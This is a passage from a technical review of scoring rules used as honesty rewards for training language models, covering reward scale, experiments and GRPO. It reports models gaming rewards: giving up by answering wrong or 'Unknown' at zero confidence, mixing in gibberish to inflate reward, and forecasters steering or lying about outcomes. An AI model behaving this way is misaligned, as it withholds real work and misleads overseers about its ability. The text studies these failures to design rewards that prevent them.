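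The shortfall of an overstated report adds up these losses over all thresholds between belief and report, with the steepness as the weight:

shortfall = ∫ (t − p)·w(t) dt, from t = p to t = q.

This is the slope formula from the first section, (p − q)·w(q), added up and with its sign reversed. Gneiting and Raftery credit the interpretation to Mark Schervish, who in 1989 compared forecasters by the decisions their forecasts support. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) gives the extreme case, a score that counts only whether the forecast fell on the correct side of 0.5 and so has all its weight at that point. Raising a report from 0.70 to 0.95 does not change this score.

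The beta family, which Buja, Stuetzle and Shen introduced in 2005, lets a designer place the weight with two numbers:

w(q) = c · q^(α−1) · (1 − q)^(β−1).

Setting both α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. For positive values, the steepness centres on α/(α + β), and larger values concentrate it more tightly. The constant c sets the scale. The next table gives the steepness of five rules after scaling each so that the wider of its two reward ranges is 1:

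| Belief | Brier | Spherical | Log, clipped at 0.001 | Beta(8,8) | Beta(2,8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 1.03 | 14.6 | under 0.001 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 1.35 | 1.61 | 0.005 | 4.30 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 2.26 | 0.69 | 1.85 | 2.22 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.83 | 0.58 | 6.28 | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 2.26 | 0.69 | 1.85 | 0.014 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 1.35 | 1.61 | 0.005 | under 0.001 |

All five rules are strictly proper (the log score only within its clipping limits), but a strictly proper rule can still discourage a given misreport only weakly. Under the Beta(2,8) rule, a pull of 0.001 would barely move the report at a belief of 0.1, but at 0.9 it would push the report all the way to 1. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, call the Beta(30,90) rule "practically non-strict". Nearly all its steepness lies between about 0.15 and 0.35, so a forecaster who always reports 0.85 scores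 practically the same as one who always reports 0.50.

Merkle and Steyvers also scored ten people who had forecast the same 21 world events. The Brier and log rankings correlated at only 0.15. One forecaster came third under the Brier score and last under the log score, because some of that person's extreme forecasts were wrong. The sample is small, but it shows that a developer who trains on one rule and evaluates on another may be measuring different errors in each.

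Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) have since applied the beta family to language-model agents in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*. At every step of a task, an agent estimates its chance of eventually succeeding, and they score the estimate with the log score, the Brier score and Beta(2,4). Beta(2,4) is steepest at 0.25, which would suit a supervisor who wants to know when a task is likely to fail.

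### Five rules as training rewards

Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of rule matters in practice. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to forecast news events from articles published before a cutoff date. The 7,076 training questions covered politics, business, sport and other subjects, with horizons of 7 to 90 days, and 27% of the events happened. They ran 200 training steps with each of five rules, keeping the data, starting model and training settings the same. Each trained model then made five forecasts on each of 965 new questions.

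The researchers also fitted a statistical model that splits each improvement over the untrained model into changes in bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall, information is how closely forecasts follow evidence that predicts the outcome, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. The last three columns give the improvement from each part as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score, and a negative number means the part got worse.

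| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |
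| Untrained | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | – | – | – |

All five rules improved the Brier score. The improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level for Beta(8,8) and at the 1% level for the other four. The steepness formulas help explain why Beta(8,8) did worst. Most of the events did not happen, so good forecasts were often low, and this rule is almost completely flat at a belief of 0.1. Training with it reduced calibration error only from 0.110 to 0.095. The two best-calibrated models were trained with log and Beta(2,8), the two steepest rules at 0.1 in the units used for training.

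The rules in this comparison differ in size as well as shape, because the researchers did not put the rewards on a common scale. In their units, the clipped log score had a total steepness of 13.8, the Brier score 2 and the beta rules 1. Some of the log score's advantage in calibration may come from its larger rewards.

The differences among the top four are too small to rank them. When Turtel and colleagues evaluated one forecast per question instead of all five, the Beta(2,8) model had the best Brier score, log score and calibration. When they took the median of the five, the Brier-trained model had the best Brier and log scores. They repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each, and the log-trained models had the slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), reversing the original order.

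The difference in calibration held up better. Over the three seeds, the average calibration error was 0.043 with the log reward and 0.066 with the Brier reward, although the worst log run (0.063) did no better than a typical Brier run. Brier training again produced forecasts that followed the evidence more closely, while log training produced less biased and less noisy ones. Turtel and colleagues suggest that Brier-trained forecasts suit users who rank questions or can average several forecasts, since averaging removes noise, and that log-trained forecasts suit users who act on a single forecast.

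The gain in information may have come from longer reasoning rather than from the shape of the rule. The two models that gained the most information also wrote the longest answers, averaging 2,692 tokens for Beta(8,8) and 1,089 for Brier, against 363 to 790 for the other three. Three of the five rules had only one run, and the study covers one model, one dataset and one set of training settings. The researchers also did not add a competing pull, so the study did not directly test whether a steeper rule resists one.

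### Forecasts that influence their own outcome

When a forecast influences the event it describes, the scoring rule itself introduces bias, because a forecaster can earn a higher score by making the outcome easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues bound the resulting error by the strength of the influence times the slope of G, divided by the steepness. The designer therefore needs more than a steep rule, since the slope of G must also be small compared with the steepness at every report.

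With two outcomes, an exponential function does this. If G(q) = exp(Kq), the slope is K·exp(Kq) and the steepness is K²·exp(Kq), so their ratio is 1/K everywhere. In the earlier example, with an influence of 0.1, a Brier forecast of 0.70 was off by 0.02. An exponential rule with K = 10 would keep the error to at most 0.1/10 = 0.01 for every forecast, and a larger K would reduce it further.

This guarantee requires extremely uneven steepness. With K = 10, the rule is about 3,000 times steeper at 0.9 than at 0.1. Halving the permitted error doubles K and squares that ratio, to about 9 million. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under any rule with this kind of guarantee, the penalty for a misreport of a given size must differ between probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. This holds even if only forecasts between 1/4 and 3/4 count. They warn that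 a model trained on such a rule may predict much worse near 1/2 than near 2/3.

The pulls described in the previous section can also easily distort reports under such a rule. Scaled to a reward range of 1, the rule with K = 10 has a steepness of only 0.0014 at a belief of 0.1. An agreement bonus with slope 0.001 would move a report under this rule from 0.10 to about 0.25, though its effect under the Brier score is negligible.

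A forecast can also be accurate and still serve the forecaster's interest. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers' reactions would make a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 correct. Because G is convex, the highest-scoring of these self-consistent forecasts is always the highest or the lowest. Under a rising exponential rule it is 0.9, so the forecaster would score best by making a bank run likely. A falling exponential would favour 0.1.

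With three or more outcomes, even the exponential solution fails. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any given strength of influence there is an error that no proper scoring rule can rule out, and for weak influence this error is at least proportional to the strength. The reason seems to be geometric. The possible forecasts over three outcomes form a triangle, and G is the height of a surface above it. The contour line through a forecast has a radius of curvature no larger than the ratio of slope to steepness, so if that ratio is tiny everywhere, every contour in the middle of the triangle must be a tiny loop. But if two forecasts in the middle are far apart, the lower one has to lie inside the contour through the higher one, so that contour can't be tiny. This argument doesn't apply to two outcomes, because the forecasts then lie on a line and there are no contour curves.

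Changing how training treats a forecast's influence on the outcome works better than changing the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues describe procedures that update the forecast while holding the outcome probabilities fixed at their current values, then let the world react and repeat. Under suitable conditions these procedures settle on a self-consistent forecast, and they never reward the forecaster for steering events. Chance still determines which self-consistent forecast the model reaches.

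Another idea is to ask for a separate forecast for each action that people might take in response, which removes the forecast's influence if it affects events only through that choice. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that ordinary proper scores can still reward lying. In an example adapted from earlier work, success has a probability of 0.5 under one action and 0.25 under another, and the decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to the first action and an average Brier score of −0.25. If the forecaster claims 0.2 for the first action, the decision maker takes the second, and the forecaster averages −0.19. A steeper scoring rule would not help, because the false forecast is never tested when the first action isn't taken. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson,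 2025) proposes scoring several forecasters against each other in a zero-sum contest, which removes their incentive to influence the choice of action.

### Matching the rule to the beliefs and the errors

A designer should first find out where the model's beliefs usually lie, for example from its success rates on groups of similar questions. The news forecasts show how badly a rule can do when its steepness lies elsewhere. The most damaging kind of error then narrows the choice:

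- If beliefs range widely or the designer cannot predict them, the Brier score is the safest bounded rule.
- If most beliefs lie between about 0.3 and 0.7, for example because users push the model on doubtful questions, the spherical score or a mild beta rule such as Beta(2,2) adds steepness there. Scaled to a range of 1, Beta(2,2) has a steepness of 3 at a belief of 0.5 and still keeps 1.1 at 0.9.
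- If the difference between 99% and 99.9% matters, as it may for claims that something is safe, the log score is the natural choice. The clipping limit should be no more extreme than the finest distinction that users need. With limits of 0.01 and 0.99 and a range of 1, the steepness at a belief of 0.5 is 0.87, compared with 0.43 for limits of 0.0001 and 0.9999.
- If overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence, a rule that gets steeper towards certainty penalizes it more. The log score does this at both ends, and a beta rule with β = 1 and α above 1 does it only for high probabilities.
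- If users act at a known threshold, a beta rule can centre on it. The sum α + β should stay small unless the threshold is certain, because a tightly concentrated rule barely penalizes misreports elsewhere.

Other goals restrict the choice further, since the rule may have to work alongside a reward for correct answers or give the model an incentive to check its work.

Averaging a beta rule with the Brier score makes it safer to concentrate steepness in one region. The average is still strictly proper, and it has a range of 1 if both rules do. Its steepness never drops below 1, so a constant pull can shift a report at most twice as far as it would under the Brier score alone.

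## Setting the size of the honesty reward

Multiplying the whole honesty reward by a reward scale k makes it steeper everywhere, whereas choosing a rule only moves a limited amount of steepness to where it is most useful. Under the Brier score, a competing pull with slope b then shifts the report by b/(2k), so doubling the reward halves the shift. A larger k also strengthens the honesty reward relative to a KL penalty. In the earlier example, multiplying the honesty reward by ten lowered the mean report from 0.84 to 0.74.

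If the honesty reward is the only incentive, its size doesn't affect which report is best. Raising k makes the honesty reward larger relative to everything else in training, though some training algorithms cancel part of this change, as the next section explains. The other incentives usually include a reward for correct answers, which limits how large k can be.

### When a wrong answer pays better

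Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer, minus k times the Brier penalty. With an honest report, a model with belief p expects

p − k·p(1 − p).

The second term lowers even an honest model's reward, because an uncertain answer always has some Brier penalty. A model can avoid the penalty by giving up, which means deliberately answering wrong with a confidence of 0, for a reward of 0. An honest attempt earns less than that on average whenever p is below 1 − 1/k, which is possible only if k is above 1.

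| Scale k | Shift from a pull of 0.1 | Giving up pays for beliefs below | Expected reward of an honest attempt at a belief of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.150 | never | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.050 | never | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 0.75 | −0.54 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.90 | −1.80 |

With the tenfold increase that helped against the KL penalty, the model would therefore do better to give up on every question where it is less than 90% sure.

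The limit applies to the ratio between the two rewards, not their absolute size. Tan and colleagues prove that multiplying the correctness reward and the honesty reward by the same positive number never creates an incentive to give up. A developer can therefore give a reward of 10 for a correct answer and subtract ten times the Brier penalty, so that an outside incentive such as an agreement bonus shifts the report a tenth as far. But this scaling also weakens the KL penalty's effect on everything else the model does. If these are the only rewards, multiplying them by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

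Developers who prefer no answer to a guess can use the effect on purpose. If abstaining counts as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, setting k = 1/(1 − t) means that abstaining earns more reward than answering when the model's belief that its answer is correct is below t. For t = 0.2, k is 1.25. The experiments below suggest that training can overshoot such a threshold badly.

### The condition for any scoring rule

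Damani and colleagues proved that k = 1 is safe for the Brier score and found the corresponding condition for other rules. Let λ be the reward for a correct answer and S the scoring rule, including its scale. An honest model expects λp + G(p), which has slope λ + G′(p). G′(p) is the slope of the tangent line at p, which equals S(p, 1) − S(p, 0). The expected reward therefore never falls as the chance of being right rises, provided that

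λ ≥ S(p, 0) − S(p, 1) for every p.

For the Brier score with scale k, the right-hand side is k(1 − 2p), which is largest at p = 0, where it equals k. A correctness reward of 1 therefore allows k up to 1. For the plain log score, the right-hand side is k·ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite correctness reward is large enough. If the lowest confidence a model can report is 0.001, the right-hand side is at most k·ln 999, or about 6.9k, and a correctness reward of 1 allows k up to about 0.145.

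Tan and colleagues allow the reward for a correct answer to depend on the stated confidence in any smooth way. They require three properties of a reward that a model cannot game by giving up:

- Higher confidence raises the reward for a correct answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- The honest report has the highest expected reward.
- With honest reports, the expected reward rises with the chance of being right.

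The second property implies the first. The third then requires only that, at the lowest possible confidence, a correct answer receives at least as much reward as a wrong one. Under the Brier reward, the two values are 1 − k and 0, so k can again be at most 1.

The comparison also works for rewards that are not standard scoring rules. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) describes a reward that sorts answers into "certain" and "uncertain". A correct answer earns 1. The reward then adds β if the answer is correct and certain or wrong and uncertain, and subtracts β otherwise. If we ignore a further term based on each question's past accuracy, an uncertain correct answer earns 1 − β and an uncertain wrong answer earns β. The wrong answer earns more when β is above 0.5, so the safe range for β ends there.

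The condition describes what a reward favours, and a model can exploit a reward that violates it even if the model has no slightly worse answers to choose from. As Tan and colleagues point out, the model can give its best answer some of the time and gibberish the rest, and report the resulting success rate as its confidence. Its confidence would match its success rate, as it would if the model always gave its best answer and reported honestly, but its expected reward would be higher.

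### Experiments with the combined reward

Damani and colleagues used the Brier score with k = 1. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model from the first section on 15,000 mathematics problems. Training with the combined reward gave a calibration error of 0.10 and an accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 0.26 and 72.9% when training on correctness alone.

The gains carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. The model trained on HotpotQA, the dataset of multi-passage questions, had an average calibration error of 0.21 on six other datasets, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model and 0.46 for the correctness-only model. The benefit also varied between models. For Qwen3-8B, the combined reward reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

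Most of the improvement in calibration on HotpotQA came from the reward, not from the instruction to reason about uncertainty. Giving that instruction to the correctness-only model reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the combined reward had an error of only 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the uncertainty analysis.

The researchers tested the log score with a guessing game that had five options with hidden probabilities. The model saw up to five past draws and could either predict the next one or answer −1 with a confidence of 0. With the Brier reward, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time. With the log reward, it soon answered −1 almost every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect.

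The same log reward did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. However, the test questions included all the passages needed to answer them, while two-thirds of the training questions lacked at least one needed passage. A model that had learned to give up only when evidence was missing could still have done well on this test.

### Accuracy losses above the limit

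To look for this kind of selective failure, Tan and colleagues sorted questions by difficulty. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on four datasets and repeated part of the experiment with Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B. BigMath and DeepMath contain mathematics problems. HotpotQA-Modified removes two passages from each question. Neither passage is relevant in the easy version, one is relevant in the medium version, and both are relevant in the hard version. The table gives Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy in per cent. All the rewards include 1 for a correct answer.

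| Questions | Correctness only | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Log, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, medium | 75.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 27.5 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 20.2 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 | 6.2 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
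| DeepMath, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath, medium | 39.4 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At k = 1, accuracy stayed within about two points of correctness-only training. At k = 2, the model lost 16% of its correct answers on the easy HotpotQA-Modified questions, 45% on the medium ones and 54% on the hard ones. On DeepMath it stopped solving problems altogether. By the end of some runs, it was answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The larger losses under the log score fit the theory, since giving up has the higher expected reward under that score when the model's belief in its answer is below about 0.65, compared with 0.50 under the Brier reward with k = 2.

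The theory does not predict every result in the table. Giving up should have increased the expected reward on most hard BigMath questions, yet accuracy there barely changed at k = 2. Giving up also should not have increased the expected reward on DeepMath problems that the model usually solved. These mismatches may be because the model learned one habit for each dataset as a whole. The correctness-only model was right about two-thirds of the time on BigMath and HotpotQA, where k = 2 did little harm, and less than half the time on the other two datasets. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when gaming occurs to future work. They also warn that overall accuracy can rise during training while the model gives up on some questions, which would hide the problem.

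### Why k = 1 can already be too high

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, trained language models to answer questions with a search tool and compared the Brier reward at k = 1 and k = 1/3. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, a 3-billion-parameter model had the following results:

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 |
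| Brier, k = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 |
| Brier, k = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 |

A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy also fell at k = 1, from 45.7% to 28.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 61.1% to 65.2% on Natural Questions but fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on a set of factual questions it had not trained on. At k = 1/3, it scored 40.5% on that set. The very low calibration error at k = 1 is partly misleading, because a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 counts as perfectly calibrated.

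The guarantee at k = 1 assumes honest reports, and a model at the start of training is often far from honest. A model with belief p that reports q expects

p − k·[p(1 − p) + (q − p)²].

Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 34.3% of Natural Questions correctly when it could search. Its average confidence was about 0.90 on a set of questions that it got wrong. If that figure is typical of its wrong answers, the penalty for them at k = 1 lowers the average reward per question by at least 0.53, while correct answers raise it by 0.34. The model could therefore increase its reward either by lowering its confidence or by giving up. At k = 1/3, the penalty for the same errors is about 0.18, so trying to answer brings more reward than giving up even before the model has learned to be honest.

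Even an honest model has little incentive to try on hard questions. At k = 1 the expected reward is p², so raising the chance of success from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01. At k = 1/3 the same improvement adds 0.07. A small penalty for long answers could outweigh a gain of 0.01 but not one of 0.07.

Xuan and colleagues also tried a reward that keeps every correct answer clearly above every wrong one. A correct answer earns 1 + β₁·(1 − (1 − q)²) and a wrong one loses β₂·q². With it, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 45.5% accuracy on Natural Questions and a calibration error of 0.303, both slightly better than at k = 1/3. If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, the reward is the Brier reward with k = β/(1 + β), multiplied by 1 + β, so k is always below 1. If they differ, the reward is not proper. For example, when β₂ is twice β₁, a model whose confidence is 0.70 gets the highest expected reward by reporting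 0.54.

Another option is to increase k during training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses a calibration reward based on how well a model's sampled answers agree with each other. Early in training, a correct answer is often alone among many wrong ones and can get the lowest calibration reward in its group. The method therefore adds 1 for correctness and starts with a calibration weight below 1.

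Damani and colleagues tried to avoid the conflict by applying the honesty reward to only part of the output. They took a model already trained for accuracy and trained it further with only a Brier reward. When they applied this reward to the whole output, accuracy fell to 0. When they applied it only to the stated confidence and the analysis before it, accuracy was 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08. The combined reward produced a lower calibration error, 0.03, but limiting the Brier reward to the confidence and analysis gives the model no direct incentive to choose a wrong answer.

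### Unequal penalties for overconfidence and underconfidence

Rewards that satisfy the condition can still treat overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Tan and colleagues arranged eight such rewards on a spectrum. The rewards towards the overconfident end penalize an overstated confidence less than an equally large understatement, and those towards the underconfident end do the reverse. Correctness-only training and the Brier score treat both errors alike, but the researchers place correctness-only training at the overconfident end because the other rewards there approach it as their parameter grows. All eight pay 1 for a correct answer at full confidence and 0 for a wrong one at zero confidence. Their formulas give these values for the steepness:

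| Reward | At 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 1.67 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 2.82 | 1.32 | 0.86 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 2.35 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Brier, k = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 1.72 | 2.17 | 2.96 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 1.45 | 2.23 | 4.78 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1.11 | 2 | 10 |

The truthful report is optimal under every reward except correctness-only, which gives every report the same reward. Unequal penalties for reporting too high and too low matter when a model cannot hit the truthful report exactly. Suppose its belief is 0.70, but its reports land 0.10 above or below their centre, equally often. Under the Brier-log hybrid, reporting 0.80 loses 0.022 in expected reward relative to reporting 0.70, and reporting 0.60 loses 0.014. The best centre for the reports is therefore about 0.67, whereas under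 the Brier score it is 0.70.

As predicted, models trained with rewards nearer the overconfident end tended to have higher average confidence relative to their accuracy. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where many answers had an invalid format.

The difference could have come from unequal penalties or from steepness at high confidence, because the order of the spectrum is the same for both, as the last column shows. Language models often start out overconfident, and a reward that is flat near 0.9 corrects less of that overconfidence, even if its penalties are symmetric. Either explanation is a reason to avoid the overconfident end of the spectrum unless the starting model reports too little confidence.

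### Adding steepness near certainty

The limit on k does not prevent a designer from making the reward steeper at high confidence. As the report rises, the reward for a correct answer grows at the rate (1 − q)·w(q). If that reward ends at 1 and may not start below 0, then

∫ (1 − q)·w(q) dq ≤ 1.

Steepness near certainty uses little of this budget, because 1 − q is small there. The penalty for a wrong answer grows at the rate q·w(q), and the condition does not limit this penalty.

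The Brier-log hybrid uses this by giving a reward of q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so its steepness is 1/(1 − q). At a belief of 0.9, a pull of 0.02 shifts the report by about 0.002, compared with 0.010 under the Brier score at k = 1.

The extra steepness has drawbacks. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, a wrong answer at the highest possible confidence, about 0.995, lost 4.3 under the hybrid, compared with about 1 under the Brier score. When a model thinks it is unlikely to be right, the expected reward for an honest attempt is only about half what it is under the Brier score, where the incentive to try is already weak. Accuracy on easy DeepMath problems fell from 53.1% with correctness-only training to 33.1%, and on medium ones from 39.4% to 22.6%. On the other three datasets it fell by no more than 2.5 points.

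A log score with a small k reduced accuracy less. The lowest confidence in these experiments was 1/202, which made k = 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, safe. With this reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was never more than 1.2 points below its accuracy with correctness-only training. The reward's steepness is about 19 at a belief of 0.99 but 0.75 at 0.5, where it is less than half as steep as the Brier score. It therefore suits a developer who cares mainly about near-certain claims.

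### A procedure for picking the scale

1. Calculate how much honesty reward the competing pull requires. If b is 0.1 and the largest acceptable shift is 0.02, the Brier penalty needs a multiplier of at least 0.1/(2 × 0.02) = 2.5.
2. Set the ratio of honesty to correctness separately. At the lowest confidence the model can report, a correct answer should pay clearly more than a wrong one. For the Brier score, k between 1/3 and 1/2 is a reasonable starting point, though the evidence for it comes from small models.
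3. Reach the required multiplier by scaling both rewards together. With k = 0.5, a multiplier of 2.5 means paying 5 for a correct answer. If the KL penalty becomes too weak as a result, reduce the competing pull instead.
4. Before training, sort the questions by difficulty and calculate the starting model's average reward in each group, using its actual confidence reports. If a group's average is below 0, giving up would already be an improvement there, so begin with a smaller k.
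5. Run short pilots at several values of k, along with a correctness-only run for comparison. Track accuracy in each difficulty group and the share of answers with a confidence near 0. Calibration error alone would make a model that has given up look excellent.
6. Keep the largest k at which no group loses more accuracy than repeated runs differ by chance. If the remaining shift is still too large, change where the rule is steep or apply the honesty reward only to the confidence statement.

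## Getting a small reward difference through the training algorithm

The scoring rule and its scale determine which report earns the most on average, but a training algorithm updates the model using the rewards of sampled outputs. Chance variation in outcomes can hide a small difference in average reward, and some algorithms process rewards in a way that changes which report does best. Training with a correct reward may therefore leave a small error in place or even enlarge it.

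### How many outcomes a small error takes

Suppose a model's belief is 0.70 and training compares two reports, the honest 0.70 and 0.80, under the Brier score. If the answer is right, the honest report earns 0.05 less than the other. If the answer is wrong, it earns 0.15 more. On average, the honest report earns 0.01 more, which is the shortfall described in the first section.

The two possible differences are 0.20 apart, so the difference on a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.092, about nine times the average lead of 0.01. Over N outcomes, the expected total lead grows in proportion to N, but its standard deviation grows only with √N, so the two are equal after (0.092/0.01)² ≈ 84 outcomes. At that point the report of 0.80 is still ahead about one time in six, and after 336 outcomes about one time in forty.

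A stated confidence of 0.70 gets a better Brier score than 0.80 whenever fewer than 75% of the answers are right. If a model is right 70% of the time, its observed success rate over 84 answers has a standard error of 0.05, so 75% is only one standard error above the true rate.

The same calculation works for any smooth proper scoring rule and a small error d. The average lead is about ½·w·d². The gap between the two possible differences is the change in G′ from one report to the other, or about w·d, so the standard deviation is w·d·√(p(1 − p)). Dividing one by the other gives

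signal-to-noise ratio on one outcome ≈ d / (2·√(p(1 − p))), and outcomes needed ≈ 4p(1 − p) / d².

The steepness w and the reward scale k both cancel, so a steeper rule or a larger reward resists a competing pull better but does not reveal a small error any sooner. In the example, detecting the error takes 77 outcomes under the log score, 84 under the Brier score and 91 under the spherical score. The choice of rule matters more when the error is large relative to the distance from certainty. Separating a report of 0.999 from a belief of 0.99 takes 489 outcomes under the Brier score and 267 under the log score.

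At a belief of 0.70, detecting an error of 0.03 takes 933 outcomes, and detecting an error of 0.01 takes 8,400. The outcomes can come from different questions. If a model overstates its confidence by the same amount everywhere, every training question helps correct it, but if it does so only when a user sounds enthusiastic, only questions from users who sound enthusiastic help.

The figure of 84 also assumes that the algorithm scores both reports on the same outcome, as it does when several forecasts concern one event. When a model answers questions, each sampled output usually has its own answer, and one may be right while the other is wrong. The chance difference between the answers then adds to the noise:

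| What the two reports are scored on | Standard deviation of the difference | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same outcome, Brier score | 0.092 | 84 |
| Separate outcomes, Brier score | 0.33 | 1,092 |
| Separate outcomes, Brier score plus 1 for a right answer | 0.97 | 9,492 |

The correctness bonus doesn't change which report is best, but it adds noise, so finding the honest report takes almost nine times as many samples. Applying the honesty reward only to the confidence statement removes the noise from the bonus. Sampling several confidence statements after the same answer removes the rest of the extra noise and brings the number of samples back to 84.

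### When the sampled reports barely differ

Training would be slow near the truth even without noise. The result by Razin and colleagues mentioned earlier shows that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Reward variance measures how much the reward varies among the outputs that a model is likely to give to one prompt. If it falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold. When the variance is low, the gradient of the training objective and its higher derivatives are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

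The theorem holds even if the reward ranks every pair of outputs correctly, because a ranking does not determine how far apart the rewards are. A second theorem, for a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for each output, shows that for any starting model, some reward that ranks every pair correctly produces arbitrarily slow progress, while another that ranks almost every pair incorrectly but places one good output far above the rest produces fast progress.

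To test this, the researchers trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on prompts from a public preference dataset, using a strong existing reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. They compared five newly trained reward models with a sixth, compressed reward that kept the true ranking but moved the rewards closer together. On a common scale, the compressed reward had a variance of 0.111, while the others ranged from 0.314 to 0.630. The reward model with the highest variance ranked only 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs correctly, but true reward rose significantly faster under it than under the compressed reward, which ranked every pair correctly.

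After one pass through the data, reward variance correlated at 0.982 with the increase in the reward used for training and at 0.834 with the increase in true reward. These correlations are based on only six rewards (the five newly trained reward models and the squeezed one). High variance is also a limited goal, because with longer training the imperfect rewards stopped raising the true reward sooner, and some of the gains could reverse.

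Average rewards vary little near the optimum of a proper scoring rule. If a model's reports are normally distributed around its belief with standard deviation s, their Brier scores, averaged over outcomes, have a variance of 2s⁴. Halving s cuts this variance to a sixteenth and makes the minimum training time about 2.5 times as long. A larger reward scale raises the variance and can speed up training, but it amplifies the noise from chance outcomes just as much.

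Reports can also cluster far from the truth. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected push on each confidence value is its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's average. Suppose a model has a belief of 0.70 and reports either 0.70 or 0.90, and that reporting 0.70 earns 0.04 more on average. If it gives each report half the time, the push towards 0.70 is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. If it reports 0.70 only 1% of the time, the push is about 0.0004, which is 25 times weaker, even though the model is further from honest.

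The second case is closer to how current models behave. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and most were one of a few high values, even when the answer was wrong. Training one of the models with a Brier reward lowered its calibration error but did not make it better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. On a harder mathematics test, its success rate was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

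To address this, they use supervised training before reinforcement learning to teach the model to report a wider range of confidence levels. They sample 50 answers per question, assign each a target confidence based on the question's success rate and whether the answer is correct, and balance the examples across that range. This improved calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried and kept accuracy similar.

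Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, compute the model's confidence from token probabilities instead of sampling it as a report. The model's output ends at a slot where they compare the probabilities of two reserved tokens, and the first token's share of the combined probability is the confidence. Since that share varies smoothly with the model's parameters, they can train on the exact slope of the squared error, and the model doesn't have to sample a better number first. This removes the noise from sampling the report, but not the noise from the outcome. The method had the best calibration of those they compared on mathematics and code.

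### Why group normalisation does not restore the lost scale

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As the first section described, GRPO compares each output's reward with the average reward for its question. The standard version then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question, a step called group normalisation. A tiny constant added to the divisor prevents division by zero.

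Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reward scale. Multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten, so the advantages stay the same. The size of the honesty reward relative to a competing bonus in the same sum still matters, but scaling up the whole sum no longer weakens a KL penalty that the algorithm applies separately.

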